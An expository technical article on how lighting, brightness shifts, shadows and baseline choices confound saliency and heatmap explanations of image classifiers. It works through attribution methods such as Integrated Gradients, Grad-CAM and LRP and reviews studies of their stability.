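# Confounding factors in saliency and heatmap explanations of image classifiers

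## How heatmaps are made and how image conditions can enter them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "bicycle". A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an image-sized map of scores for how much each pixel or region mattered to one of those outputs. An attribution method is a procedure that computes a heatmap from a classifier and an image. People use heatmaps to check what a classifier bases its outputs on. A doctor who receives an automatic reading of a retinal scan may want to know which part of the scan produced it, and a developer may want to know whether a dog detector responds to dogs or to lawns.

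Suppose someone photographs a white dog asleep on a lawn in full sun, and again an hour later, when a tree's shadow covers the dog's head. A classifier labels both pictures "dog", but the first heatmap is bright on the head and the second on the hindquarters. The dog's head is the same in both pictures, but the light on it has changed. Light is an image condition, a property of how the picture was made, like contrast, blur or colour cast. The shape of the head is an object feature, a property of the thing in the picture. A change of light can alter what the classifier computes about the dog. It can also alter the heatmap through the attribution method's arithmetic alone, without changing the classifier's computation. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of both computations.

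### What the classifier computes

Most experiments on heatmaps use convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) briefly describes their standard design. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the previous layer, then applies the rectified linear function, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative values into zero. Often it then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max pooling. The output of one filter across the whole picture is called a feature map. The last layers combine the feature maps into one score S per class, and a softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by dividing exp(S) for each class by the sum of exp(S) over all classes.

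A heatmap can explain either the score or the probability that a classifier gives a class, and the choice can affect which pixels it marks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the score, since the probability of one class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A heatmap for the probability of "dog" may therefore mark pixels that count against "cat".

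### The attribution methods

Below, S is the score of the class being explained and xᵢ is the value of pixel i (strictly, of one of its colour channels).

The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, drops the sign, and keeps the largest value across the colour channels:

score of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

One backward pass through the network yields all the slopes. A large slope means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but it doesn't measure how much the pixel's current value adds to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with an investor whose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment has the larger slope, 10 compared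 with 1.05. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000.

Gradient times input answers the question about contributions:

score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that this method is a first-order expansion of the classifier around an all-zero image. That image therefore serves as a baseline, even though the user never picks one. The baseline is a black image if zero encodes black, but it is the average training image if the programmer first subtracts that average from every picture, as Zeiler and Fergus did.

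Slopes have a blind spot where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both methods above assign x nothing, although x made all the difference between 0 and 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, has the user name a baseline image x′ and averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the picture:

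score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, half of the path from 0 to 2 has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so x receives the correct score, 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks Integrated Gradients as the most widely used method of its family.

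Grad-CAM works deeper in the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to object parts and still preserve their position. For each feature map Aₖ they average the slope of S over all positions in the map, which gives a weight αₖ, and then they add up the weighted maps and discard negative values:

heatmap = relu(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

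By their reasoning, the discarded values probably belong to other classes. For the VGG network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. Each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so a shadow's sharp border cannot appear sharp in the map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, hands the score back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation rule: the relevance in every layer must add up to the classifier's output. A unit k with relevance Rₖ shares it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, where aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection:

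share of input i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If a unit holds relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. If an input's contribution and the total have opposite signs, its relevance and the unit's do too. The formula divides by the total contribution, so it fails when that total is zero. The variant LRP-ε adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep the formula stable, while LRP-αβ gives separate weights to positive and negative contributions. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-ε gives the same result as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU.

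Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, runs the network's operations in reverse. It starts from one activation and sets the others in that layer to zero. Then, layer by layer down to the pixels, it puts each value back where max pooling found the maximum, sets negative values to zero, and applies the same filters flipped. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this matches the ordinary gradient except at the ReLU steps, where the gradient passes wherever the forward signal was positive, while Deconvolution passes wherever the backward signal is positive.

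Occlusion measures how the class score changes when part of the image is covered, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face while leaving its ball in view changed the prediction to "tennis ball". In the single-pixel version, the heatmap value for pixel i is S(x) minus S with xᵢ set to a replacement value, usually zero, where S is the class score. The heatmap also depends on the size of the square. In examples by Ancona and colleagues, only the larger squares produced maps centred on the main subject, because hiding one small patch changes the score little when neighbouring patches contain the same information.

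Shapley values, which come from game theory, address that problem by hiding features in every combination. The Shapley value of a pixel is the average change in the output when the pixel switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all orders in which the pixels could be switched. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! such orders, too many to average over directly. Kernel SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, estimates the average instead. It masks random subsets of features (for photographs, usually whole regions), runs the classifier on each masked picture, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both have good formal justifications, but they can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁,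 while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that a preference for either method is "somewhat subjective".

### What a pixel value contains

To a good approximation, a pixel's value is the product of the surface's reflectance (the fraction of light it reflects) and the amount of light that falls on the surface.

pixel value = reflectance × light

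Suppose the white fur has reflectance 0.8 and the grass 0.2. In full sun, with light at 1, their pixel values are 0.8 and 0.2. In the shade of the tree, with light at 0.25, they are 0.2 and 0.05. Shaded fur and sunlit grass have the same pixel value, so that value alone cannot distinguish them. The ratio between fur and grass is 4 to 1 in either light, but the difference shrinks from 0.6 in the sun to 0.15 in the shade.

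Brightness is the overall level of the pixel values, and contrast is the spread between the lighter and darker ones. Dimmer light lowers both. A shadow is a drop in light over part of the scene, so it creates an edge in the pixel values where the surface has none. A colour cast is light of unequal strength in the red, green and blue channels. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces fine contrast but leaves the overall level unchanged. Cameras adjust exposure and alter the tonal scale, so stored values only roughly follow the product of illumination and surface reflectance. The brightness control in editing software often adds a constant to every pixel, which preserves the differences between pixels but changes their ratios, whereas a change in light preserves the ratios and changes the differences. Experimenters have used "brightness" for both operations.

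### Three routes from the light to the heatmap

The shadow on the dog can reach the heatmap through learned use, through disturbed processing, or through the attribution formula.

Learned use means that the classifier treats the condition itself as evidence. If most dogs in the training photographs stood in sunshine and most cats lay in dim rooms, bright light predicts "dog", and training favours a classifier that uses this. A heatmap that changes with the light may then be correct. But light falls on every pixel, including the dog's, so reliance on light can look like reliance on the dog. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a December 2022 interactive article from the research group Google PAIR, describes a similar case with colour. One of its cat-and-dog classifiers relied on the animal's colour, and its heatmaps highlighted the face and body, as a viewer would hope. A heatmap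 scores locations, but it doesn't show which property of a location produced the score. A smoother or better-placed heatmap would only hide learned use, which has to be corrected in training, either with photographs that show every class in every light or with an objective that penalises use of the light.

In disturbed processing, a shadow interferes with how the classifier processes the dog, even though the classifier has learned nothing about light. Take a filter unit that responds to the border between white ear and dark grass and outputs relu(difference − 0.3). In the sun the difference is 0.6 and the unit outputs 0.3, but in the shade the difference falls to 0.15 and the unit outputs zero. The network loses this evidence, although a person can still see the ear clearly. The score now depends on the sunlit hindquarters, and a faithful heatmap highlights them. Since the heatmap correctly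 shows what the classifier did, the fix should be made to the classifier or its input, either by training on pictures in varied light or by correcting the exposure before classification. Balancing the light across classes, which is the remedy for learned use, would not help if all the pictures were equally sunny.

The formula can change a heatmap even where the classifier does exactly what it did before. How much it can do so depends on where the method lets the pixel's own value in:

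| Method | How the pixel's own value enters its score |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Only by deciding which relu units are on and which maxima pooling selects |
| Gradient times input | As a factor |
| Integrated Gradients | As a factor, after subtraction of the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Through the strength of the feature maps |
| LRP-ε | As a factor, in networks with relu only |
| Deconvolution | Through the positions of the pooled maxima and the starting activation |
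| Occlusion, Kernel SHAP | Through the size of the step to the replacement value |

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S = Σwᵢxᵢ + b. Ancona and colleagues prove that for this classifier, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε and single-pixel occlusion with a zero baseline all give pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. Because the pixel value xᵢ is the product of reflectance and light, as described above, this score equals weight × reflectance × light. Halving the light everywhere halves every pixel's score, but the change is invisible once software rescales the map for display, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, where scores run from −1 in blue to 1 in red. A shadow over the head lowers only the head's scores, and rescaling can't hide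 that difference. The plain gradient stays at wᵢ in both cases.

Shaded pixels do contribute less to the sum when measured against a black image, so the map is right to fade there by that measure, but the choice of black is a convention. Suppose the same picture is stored with 0 for white and 1 for black, so that each pixel becomes 1 − xᵢ, and the weights and the constant are adjusted to match. The new classifier gives every picture the same score as the old one, but a pure white pixel, which used to receive its full weight wᵢ, now has the value zero and receives nothing. The heatmap has moved from the light surfaces to the dark ones, although the scene and the classifier's decisions are unchanged.

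Integrated Gradients makes the choice of baseline explicit, but that choice still affects the heatmap. Any pixel that equals the baseline scores exactly zero, so with a black baseline, the pure black parts of a dog's fur score zero however heavily the classifier relies on them. On the straight path from a black image to the photograph, each intermediate picture is the photograph with all its pixel values multiplied by α, which by the reflectance formula is the same scene under dimmer light. The method therefore averages the classifier's gradients over underexposed copies of the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it signifies the absence of objects and gives a near-zero score. They acknowledge that an image of random noise has the same merit, but add that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Eight years later, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep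 Networks* (2025) still gives a black image as its example of an uninformative baseline. Retraining the classifier cannot remove such effects, so the user has to choose another baseline or another method, or compare several.

The three routes can operate at once in a single pair of photographs, and the two heatmaps alone are not enough to separate them. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for a way to score attribution methods. They could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of altering the picture, faults of the model and faults of the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. The alternative is to control the conditions by experiment, which requires knowing what role lighting played in the training data.

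### Confounders, suppressors and conditions absent from training

The same shadow can be a confounder in one classifier's training data, a suppressor in another's, and absent from a third's. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines confounders and suppressors using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from cause to effect.

The place where a photograph is taken can affect both its light and its label, because it is brighter outdoors and people photographing outdoors meet more dogs than cats. Light and label don't affect each other, but the light still predicts the label because both depend on the place. Strictly, the place is the confounder, though people also use the word for the light. An object feature, by contrast, is caused directly by what the label names, as being a dog gives the animal its muzzle. Clark and colleagues point out that a classifier can exploit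 either association equally well, and that ordinary training gives it no way to tell them apart. The difference matters when the classifier is used on photographs where the relationship between place and label has changed, such as those from an animal shelter that photographs all its animals indoors. If the place's effects on light and label both stay stable, a classifier that relies on a confounded feature may keep working indefinitely.

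For a suppressor, the circles are the label, the light, and the value of a pixel on the animal. Arrows run into the pixel from the label, because the two species differ in fur, and from the light, because the pixel value is a product of reflectance and light. The light and the label have no arrow between them and no common cause, so the light by itself carries no information about the class. But a classifier that can estimate the light, say from a wall behind the animal, can correct for it and recover the reflectance of the fur. Clark and colleagues stress that the best possible classifier must use suppressors where they exist, so a heatmap that marks the wall may be accurate about the computation and still mislead anyone who reads it as "the wall is evidence for a dog". Classifiers learn to use both confounders and suppressors, but only the reliance on confounders is worth breaking. Doing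 so protects the classifier against a change of setting, while breaking the reliance on a suppressor only lowers accuracy.

Neither diagram covers a condition that never occurred in training. If every training photograph was taken in even daylight, the classifier could not have learned to treat the glare of a flash as a clue to any label, or to cancel it out. Its response to a flash is a by-product of filters that formed for other purposes. Any heatmap score on the flash must therefore come from the flash disturbing the classifier's processing or from the heatmap formula.

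## Brightness shifts that leave the prediction unchanged

The attribution formula's own effect on a heatmap is easiest to see when the brightness changes and the classifier's output does not. Take a classifier that has only two pixels and computes the score

S = x₁ − x₂

which is roughly what a detector for a light-to-dark edge does. At (0.4, 0.2) the score is 0.2. The slopes are 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives the pixels 0.4 and −0.2. With the signs dropped, the first pixel holds 0.4 out of 0.6, or 67% of the attribution. Now add 0.3 to both pixels, as many brightness controls do. The picture becomes (0.7, 0.5) and the score is still 0.2, but gradient times input gives 0.7 and −0.5, and the first pixel's share falls to 58%. The larger the shift, the closer the share gets to 50%.

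Stronger light multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. Multiplying both pixels by 1.5 gives (0.6, 0.3), a score of 0.3, and attributions of 0.6 and −0.3. The first pixel's share is still 67%, so the heatmap looks the same once software has rescaled it for display, even though the score has risen. Adding the same amount to both pixels changes the heatmap but not the score.

The values 0.7 and −0.5 correctly give each pixel's contribution relative to a black picture, since the extra brightness adds 0.3 through one pixel and subtracts 0.3 through the other. But as measures of how much the classifier relied on each side of the edge, they vary with the exposure.

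### The input-invariance test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) turned this discrepancy into a general test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Their requirement, which they call input invariance, is that a heatmap must mirror the classifier's sensitivity to changes in the input, so a transformation that doesn't affect the classifier must not affect the heatmap.

Few trained classifiers ignore a brightness shift completely, so they constructed one that had to. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Add the same vector m to every picture, and replace b with b − w·m:

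w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The unit's output is the same as before, and so is everything computed from it. The result is a pair of networks with identical weights, differing only in their first-layer biases, that give the same scores for a picture and its shifted copy. The slopes match too, because nudging a pixel has the same effect in both networks. But gradient times input multiplies the equal slopes by unequal pixel values:

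(xᵢ + mᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ + mᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

If one accepts the requirement, the last term is the error. It contains the shift and the slope, and it cannot be detected from the classifier's output.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. They trained a network with three fully connected layers of 1,024 units on pixel values from 0 to 1, and built its twin for values from −1 to 0. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so pixels with a value of zero receive no attribution. These are the black background pixels in the original network and the pure white stroke pixels in the twin.

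They also tested several other methods. Guided Backprop combines the ordinary gradient with Deconvolution by passing a value back through a ReLU only where both the forward and backward signals are positive. PatternNet replaces the weights in the backward pass with patterns estimated from the training data. Deep Taylor Decomposition, which is related to LRP, measures each unit's inputs from a reference point, and PatternAttribution uses the data to choose that point.

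| Method | Same heatmap from both networks? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| Guided Backprop | Yes |
| PatternNet | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | No |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Yes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference (equivalent to LRP) | No |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | Yes |

SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of a picture, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

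Integrated Gradients appears twice because its result depends on the baseline. An all-zero baseline stays at zero when the pixel values shift, so it represents black for the original network and white for the twin. For their black baseline, Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the data after the shift. That baseline moves from 0 to −1 with the images, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same.

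The black baseline also fails when the shift is patterned, because a uniform baseline can't match a pattern. When m was a picture of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the heatmaps of gradient times input, of Integrated Gradients with either baseline, and of LRP. If the same boxes had been added to the baseline, the differences and slopes would have matched again, since the second network responds to x + m exactly as the first responds to x. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it derives its reference point from the covariance between inputs and outputs, which does not change when the same m is added to every input.

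They then chose a heatmap and solved for the shift that would produce it. For a given digit, gradient times input returns the desired heatmap when m equals that heatmap divided by the slopes, minus the picture itself. They used a hand-drawn cat as the heatmap and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit legible. Every attribution method they tried except PatternAttribution then showed a cat as the explanation of the digit.

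Ordinary preprocessing can shift every image by the same constant. Suppose one engineer subtracts the average training image before the picture enters the network, and another builds the same subtraction into the first-layer biases. The two models give identical outputs, but gradient times input produces different heatmaps for them. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before attribution, which helps if the normalisation undoes the particular shift, but they don't regard this as a general solution.

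The test covers only additions, and a test with multiplication would reverse some of the results in the table. Suppose a file format stores the first pixel of the two-pixel classifier at half its value, and the classifier compensates by computing 2x₁ − x₂. The picture (0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.2), and the score is still 0.2. Gradient times input again gives 0.4 and −0.2, so it passes. The plain gradient changes from (1, −1) to (2, −1), so it fails. A developer who picks the gradient because it passed in 2017 can therefore still be misled when a classifier corrects for a colour cast by rescaling the channels. The paper claims only that at least one harmless transformation misleads many methods, and it notes that the gradient cannot be expected to pass when the weights differ.

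The result does not depend on the network's small size or age. Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks today, divide a picture into patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers with a linear projection, and use attention to combine information across patches. The projection's bias can absorb a uniform shift exactly. The original design also adds a learned position vector to each patch, and these vectors could absorb a different shift for each patch, including the cat. Gradient times input must therefore fail the test on such a transformer, by the same algebra.

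### What a black baseline hides

A black baseline that shifts with the data gives the same heatmap after a uniform brightness shift, but it can fail to highlight the black parts of an object. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The network recognised a killer whale with high confidence, but the heatmap didn't highlight the whale's black parts.

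The cause is the formula, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits into two factors. "Delta" is the distance between the pixel and the baseline, and "Cumulated Gradients" are the slopes added up along the path between them. If the baseline is black, a black pixel's Delta is zero, so its score is zero too. Sturmfels and colleagues compare this to a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both 0, Integrated Gradients assigns the reading no importance, even though blood sugar that low would be fatal.

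Pixels that are dark but not black also tend to get low scores. A pixel at 0.05 has one sixteenth of the Delta of a pixel at 0.8, so it needs slopes sixteen times as steep to get the same score. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the same bias for any constant baseline. The method may overstate the importance of features far from the baseline value and understate the importance of features close to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "often pathological" because its scores don't separate importance to the model from difference from zero. On a photograph of a black dog in snow, the map can favour the snow even if the classifier depends mostly on the dog.

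What happens to a shadowed region depends on the baseline. Take the white fur from earlier, whose pixel value drops from 0.8 in the sun to 0.2 in the shade, and a linear classifier that gives the pixel a weight of 1:

| Baseline | Score in sun | Score in shade |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| White (1) | −0.2 | −0.8 |

With a black baseline, the shadow makes the fur fade from the heatmap. With a white one, the fur's score becomes four times as large in magnitude. With mid-grey, only the sign changes, which a viewer would miss if the software plotted absolute values, as Sturmfels and colleagues did. In every row the score drops by 0.6, which is exactly how much the shadow at this pixel lowers the classifier's output. For a linear classifier, the difference between the two heatmaps therefore doesn't depend on the baseline, even though each heatmap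 does. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear classifiers, because their slopes vary along the path.

When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the network's score along the path from the black image to the photograph, the score rose early and then flattened out. Most of the attribution therefore came from copies of the photograph that were still nearly black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the early part of such a path can lie outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the slopes. A heatmap for a well-exposed photograph may thus depend largely on how the network happens to react to severe underexposure.

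Sturmfels and colleagues considered several replacements for the constant baseline, each with a drawback. The maximum-distance baseline swaps every pixel for whichever extreme value is farther away, which guarantees a Delta of at least half the range. But it turns a dark object on a light ground into a light object on a dark ground, so it still contains much of the original picture and hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy removes detail but favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. An evenly lit patch of fur gets little credit because blurring barely changes it, while a sharp shadow edge changes more and can get a lot of credit if the classifier responds to it.

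A random-noise baseline doesn't favour any colour, but some of its pixels will be close to the picture's values by chance and leave speckles in the heatmap. Averaging over many random baselines removes the speckles. Expected gradients applies the same averaging to real photographs from the training set, so a missing pixel means a pixel with some other plausible value. It needs more samples than a single baseline to converge, and the expected gradients paper leaves users to decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Replacing the many photographs with their average would save that computation, but *GANMEX* (2020) observes that objects appear in different places in different photographs, so the average often resembles a uniform picture, similar to the mid-grey row of the table.

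Sturmfels and colleagues compared the candidate baselines by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and recording how quickly the score fell. Uniform noise and training photographs did well, as did the blurred baseline, especially when the test also deleted pixels by blurring them. A deletion test has to replace each deleted pixel with something, and it may favour a baseline that uses the same kind of replacement. The authors did not identify a best baseline.

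Later measurements still show a dependence on the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested ordinary Integrated Gradients on the convolutional network ResNet18 with 500 ImageNet pictures. The method's score on DiffID, a quality measure where higher is better, was 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345. It beat the competing method GIG with the zero and blurred baselines but lost narrowly with the average colour, so the choice of baseline can also change which method looks better.

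### The baseline as part of the question

Defenders of these methods reply that a heatmap should depend on its baseline, because it explains the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Replacing a black baseline with a blurred one changes the difference being explained, so the heatmap should not be expected to stay the same.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) makes this case with a network that predicts global mean temperature from maps of annual temperature. Changing the baseline changed the strength and pattern of its heatmaps. The paper counts this as a benefit, because a scientist can use one network to investigate several questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) repeats the argument on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaotic motion whose trajectories circle two lobes. With a baseline at the centre of the system, the method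 treated the two lobes roughly alike, while another baseline gave a different result. The paper notes that the network and the method were the same in both cases and "only the question differs". *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies the idea to tissue slides. It explains a slide with a tumour by comparing it with patches from tumour-free slides, which is close to what a pathologist wants to know.

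The reply is right when a user has chosen the baseline and can say what it represents. In the two-pixel classifier, 58% is correct relative to a black baseline. But gradient times input measures from whatever zero happens to encode, which the user never chose as a baseline. In the experiment with the twin networks, a user who kept the all-zero baseline was comparing the input with black in one network and white in the other.

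*Carefully choose the baseline* also suggests that a single non-informative baseline should be enough for classification, because the classes already fix the decision boundaries. The ImageNet scores above make that hard to accept, because a black image, an average colour and a blurred copy could each count as non-informative, yet the DiffID of Integrated Gradients was nearly twice as high with the best of them as with the worst.

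Someone comparing explanations of two photographs of the same dog usually wants both to be about the dog. A baseline computed from each picture comes closer to this than a fixed one. Suppose the fur is at 0.8 and the baseline is the picture's average, 0.3, so the Delta is 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the whole picture raises both values and leaves the Delta unchanged. Halving the light halves every Delta, but the shares stay the same if the slopes do. A blurred copy of the picture has the same advantage as a baseline, since brightening the picture brightens the blur equally. Neither baseline helps much with the shadow on the dog's head, which darkens the fur far more than the average.

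### Ordinary edits to photographs

The twin networks isolate the attribution formula, but people who use heatmaps have a single fixed classifier and photographs that vary. Tětková and Hansen (2023) tested that situation in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*. Changes of brightness, hue and saturation, which they call invariant edits, should leave a heatmap unchanged, while rotation, translation and scaling, which they call equivariant, should move it along with the picture. For each equivariant edit, they compared the new heatmap with a rotated, shifted or scaled copy of the old one, within the area that both pictures shared.

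The brightness edit was additive. They chose the range of each edit so that the average probability of the correct class dropped by at least 10% at one end. The ranges were ±95 for brightness, ±30 for hue, ±70 for saturation, ±18 degrees for rotation, and ±6% of the picture for translation. They drew 500 pictures from ImageNet at random and kept those that the network classified correctly, which left 391 for their main network.

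That network was a ResNet50. They also trained a VGG16 and a small EfficientNetV2, which are also convolutional, and report similar tendencies. They trained each design twice from scratch, once with a wide range of edits to the pictures and once with only a few basic edits such as cropping and flipping.

To compare two heatmaps they computed the Pearson correlation between them, and also the overlap between their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. They then plotted the correlation against the strength of the edit and took the area under the curve, as a fraction of the area it would have had if the correlation had stayed at 1. They did the same for the probability of the correct class, after shifting that curve to start at 1, and divided the first fraction by the second. If the correlation averaged 0.45 over the range and the shifted probability 0.95, the result would be 0.47. Below 1, the heatmap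 is less stable than the prediction. The results for ResNet50 include:

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 | 0.209 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 | 0.819 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 | 0.434 |
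| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 | 0.796 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.480 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 | 0.691 |

The three LRP variants are composites, which apply different redistribution rules in different layers.

In the top two rows, gradient and gradient times input score almost the same on hue, saturation, rotation, scaling and translation. They differ only on brightness, where the gradient scores 0.468 and gradient times input scores 0.330, a result the paper doesn't dwell on. We would expect this gap from the two-pixel example, because gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, and the brightness edit changes every pixel value. But the gradient's score is already low without that factor, so most of the instability must come from the gradient itself, which changes as units in the network switch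 on and off with the brightness.

Plain LRP-ε would probably have done about as badly, because it equals gradient times input in ReLU-only networks. The composite EpsilonPlusFlat scored 0.923. It keeps only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and in the layer next to the pixels it uses a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly whatever the pixel values are. The flat rule can't fully explain the score, because EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat also uses it and scored 0.662.

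Guided Backprop has the highest brightness score in the table but is a poor choice. Tětková and Hansen also ran a pixel-flipping test, blackening up to 20% of the pixels, most relevant first, and tracking the probability of the correct class. Guided Backprop and Deconvolution did badly compared with the other methods. Tětková and Hansen cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that both methods partly reconstruct the picture and depend little on the network. A reconstruction of a dog looks like the dog at any brightness, so it can be stable without explaining the prediction. The LRP composites did well on both stability and pixel flipping. However, blackening a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the pixel-flipping test cannot measure the relevance of dark objects, a problem it shares with black baselines.

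ResNet50 had almost the same brightness scores with and without training on edited pictures, and Tětková and Hansen conclude that such training does not reduce the problem. This may be because ordinary training rewards a stable output, and many different sets of slopes can produce the same output.

Their requirement is also stricter than that of Kindermans and colleagues, and easier to dispute. Input invariance compares the heatmap with the classifier's behaviour, whereas Tětková and Hansen ask for importance to stay on the same part of the object whenever the correct class stays the same. But a classifier that has learned to use brightness as evidence should get a different heatmap when the brightness changes. The requirement is even more doubtful for hue, because yellow is a feature of a goldfinch and a large enough hue shift removes it. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for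 data with biological variation* (2024) nevertheless keeps all three colour edits in the invariant group.

The predictions in this experiment weren't quite constant either, because the authors widened each range until the probability fell. Some of the changes in the heatmaps may therefore accurately reflect disturbed processing in the classifier. Dividing by the stability of the probability adjusts for the size of that disturbance but doesn't identify which heatmap changes it caused. The experiment shows that heatmaps from popular methods vary a good deal under realistic brightness changes, but largely doesn't establish how much of that variation comes from the classifier and how much from the heatmap formula.

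### Newer networks

All three networks in that study are convolutional, and rankings of attribution methods don't carry over reliably to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including a convolutional one and several kinds of vision transformer. It measured stability by the largest change in the heatmap under small perturbations of the image. Grad-CAM and its refinement Grad-CAM++ were not very robust on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention Rollout, a method made for transformers, was consistently stable but located objects poorly. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers without using the class score or its gradient. Its stability is less impressive because its map is the same for "dog" as for "cat".

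*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated pictures, includes constant maps as controls. These are perfectly stable but contain no information about the picture. Faint noise almost arbitrarily reordered the importance that Integrated Gradients and two versions of Grad-CAM assigned to pixels. On 184 images, all three methods were also worse than the constant maps at predicting how a perturbation would change the detector's output, though Grad-CAM++ was only slightly worse.

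*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter the Integrated Gradients heatmap while the prediction stays the same. It proposes a variant that gives less weight to irregular gradients along the path. Across eleven convolutional and transformer networks, this variant was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method and about equal to it on tests of whether pixel rankings are faithful.

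These three studies perturb pictures by small amounts, often with noise, which is a poor substitute for a brightness shift. In the two-pixel classifier, adding 0.03 to one pixel and subtracting it from the other changes the score by 0.06, while adding 0.03 to both leaves it unchanged. A network built on local differences can be sensitive to noise but unaffected by exposure, and a heatmap method that is robust to noise may still multiply by the pixel value, which makes its output depend on brightness.

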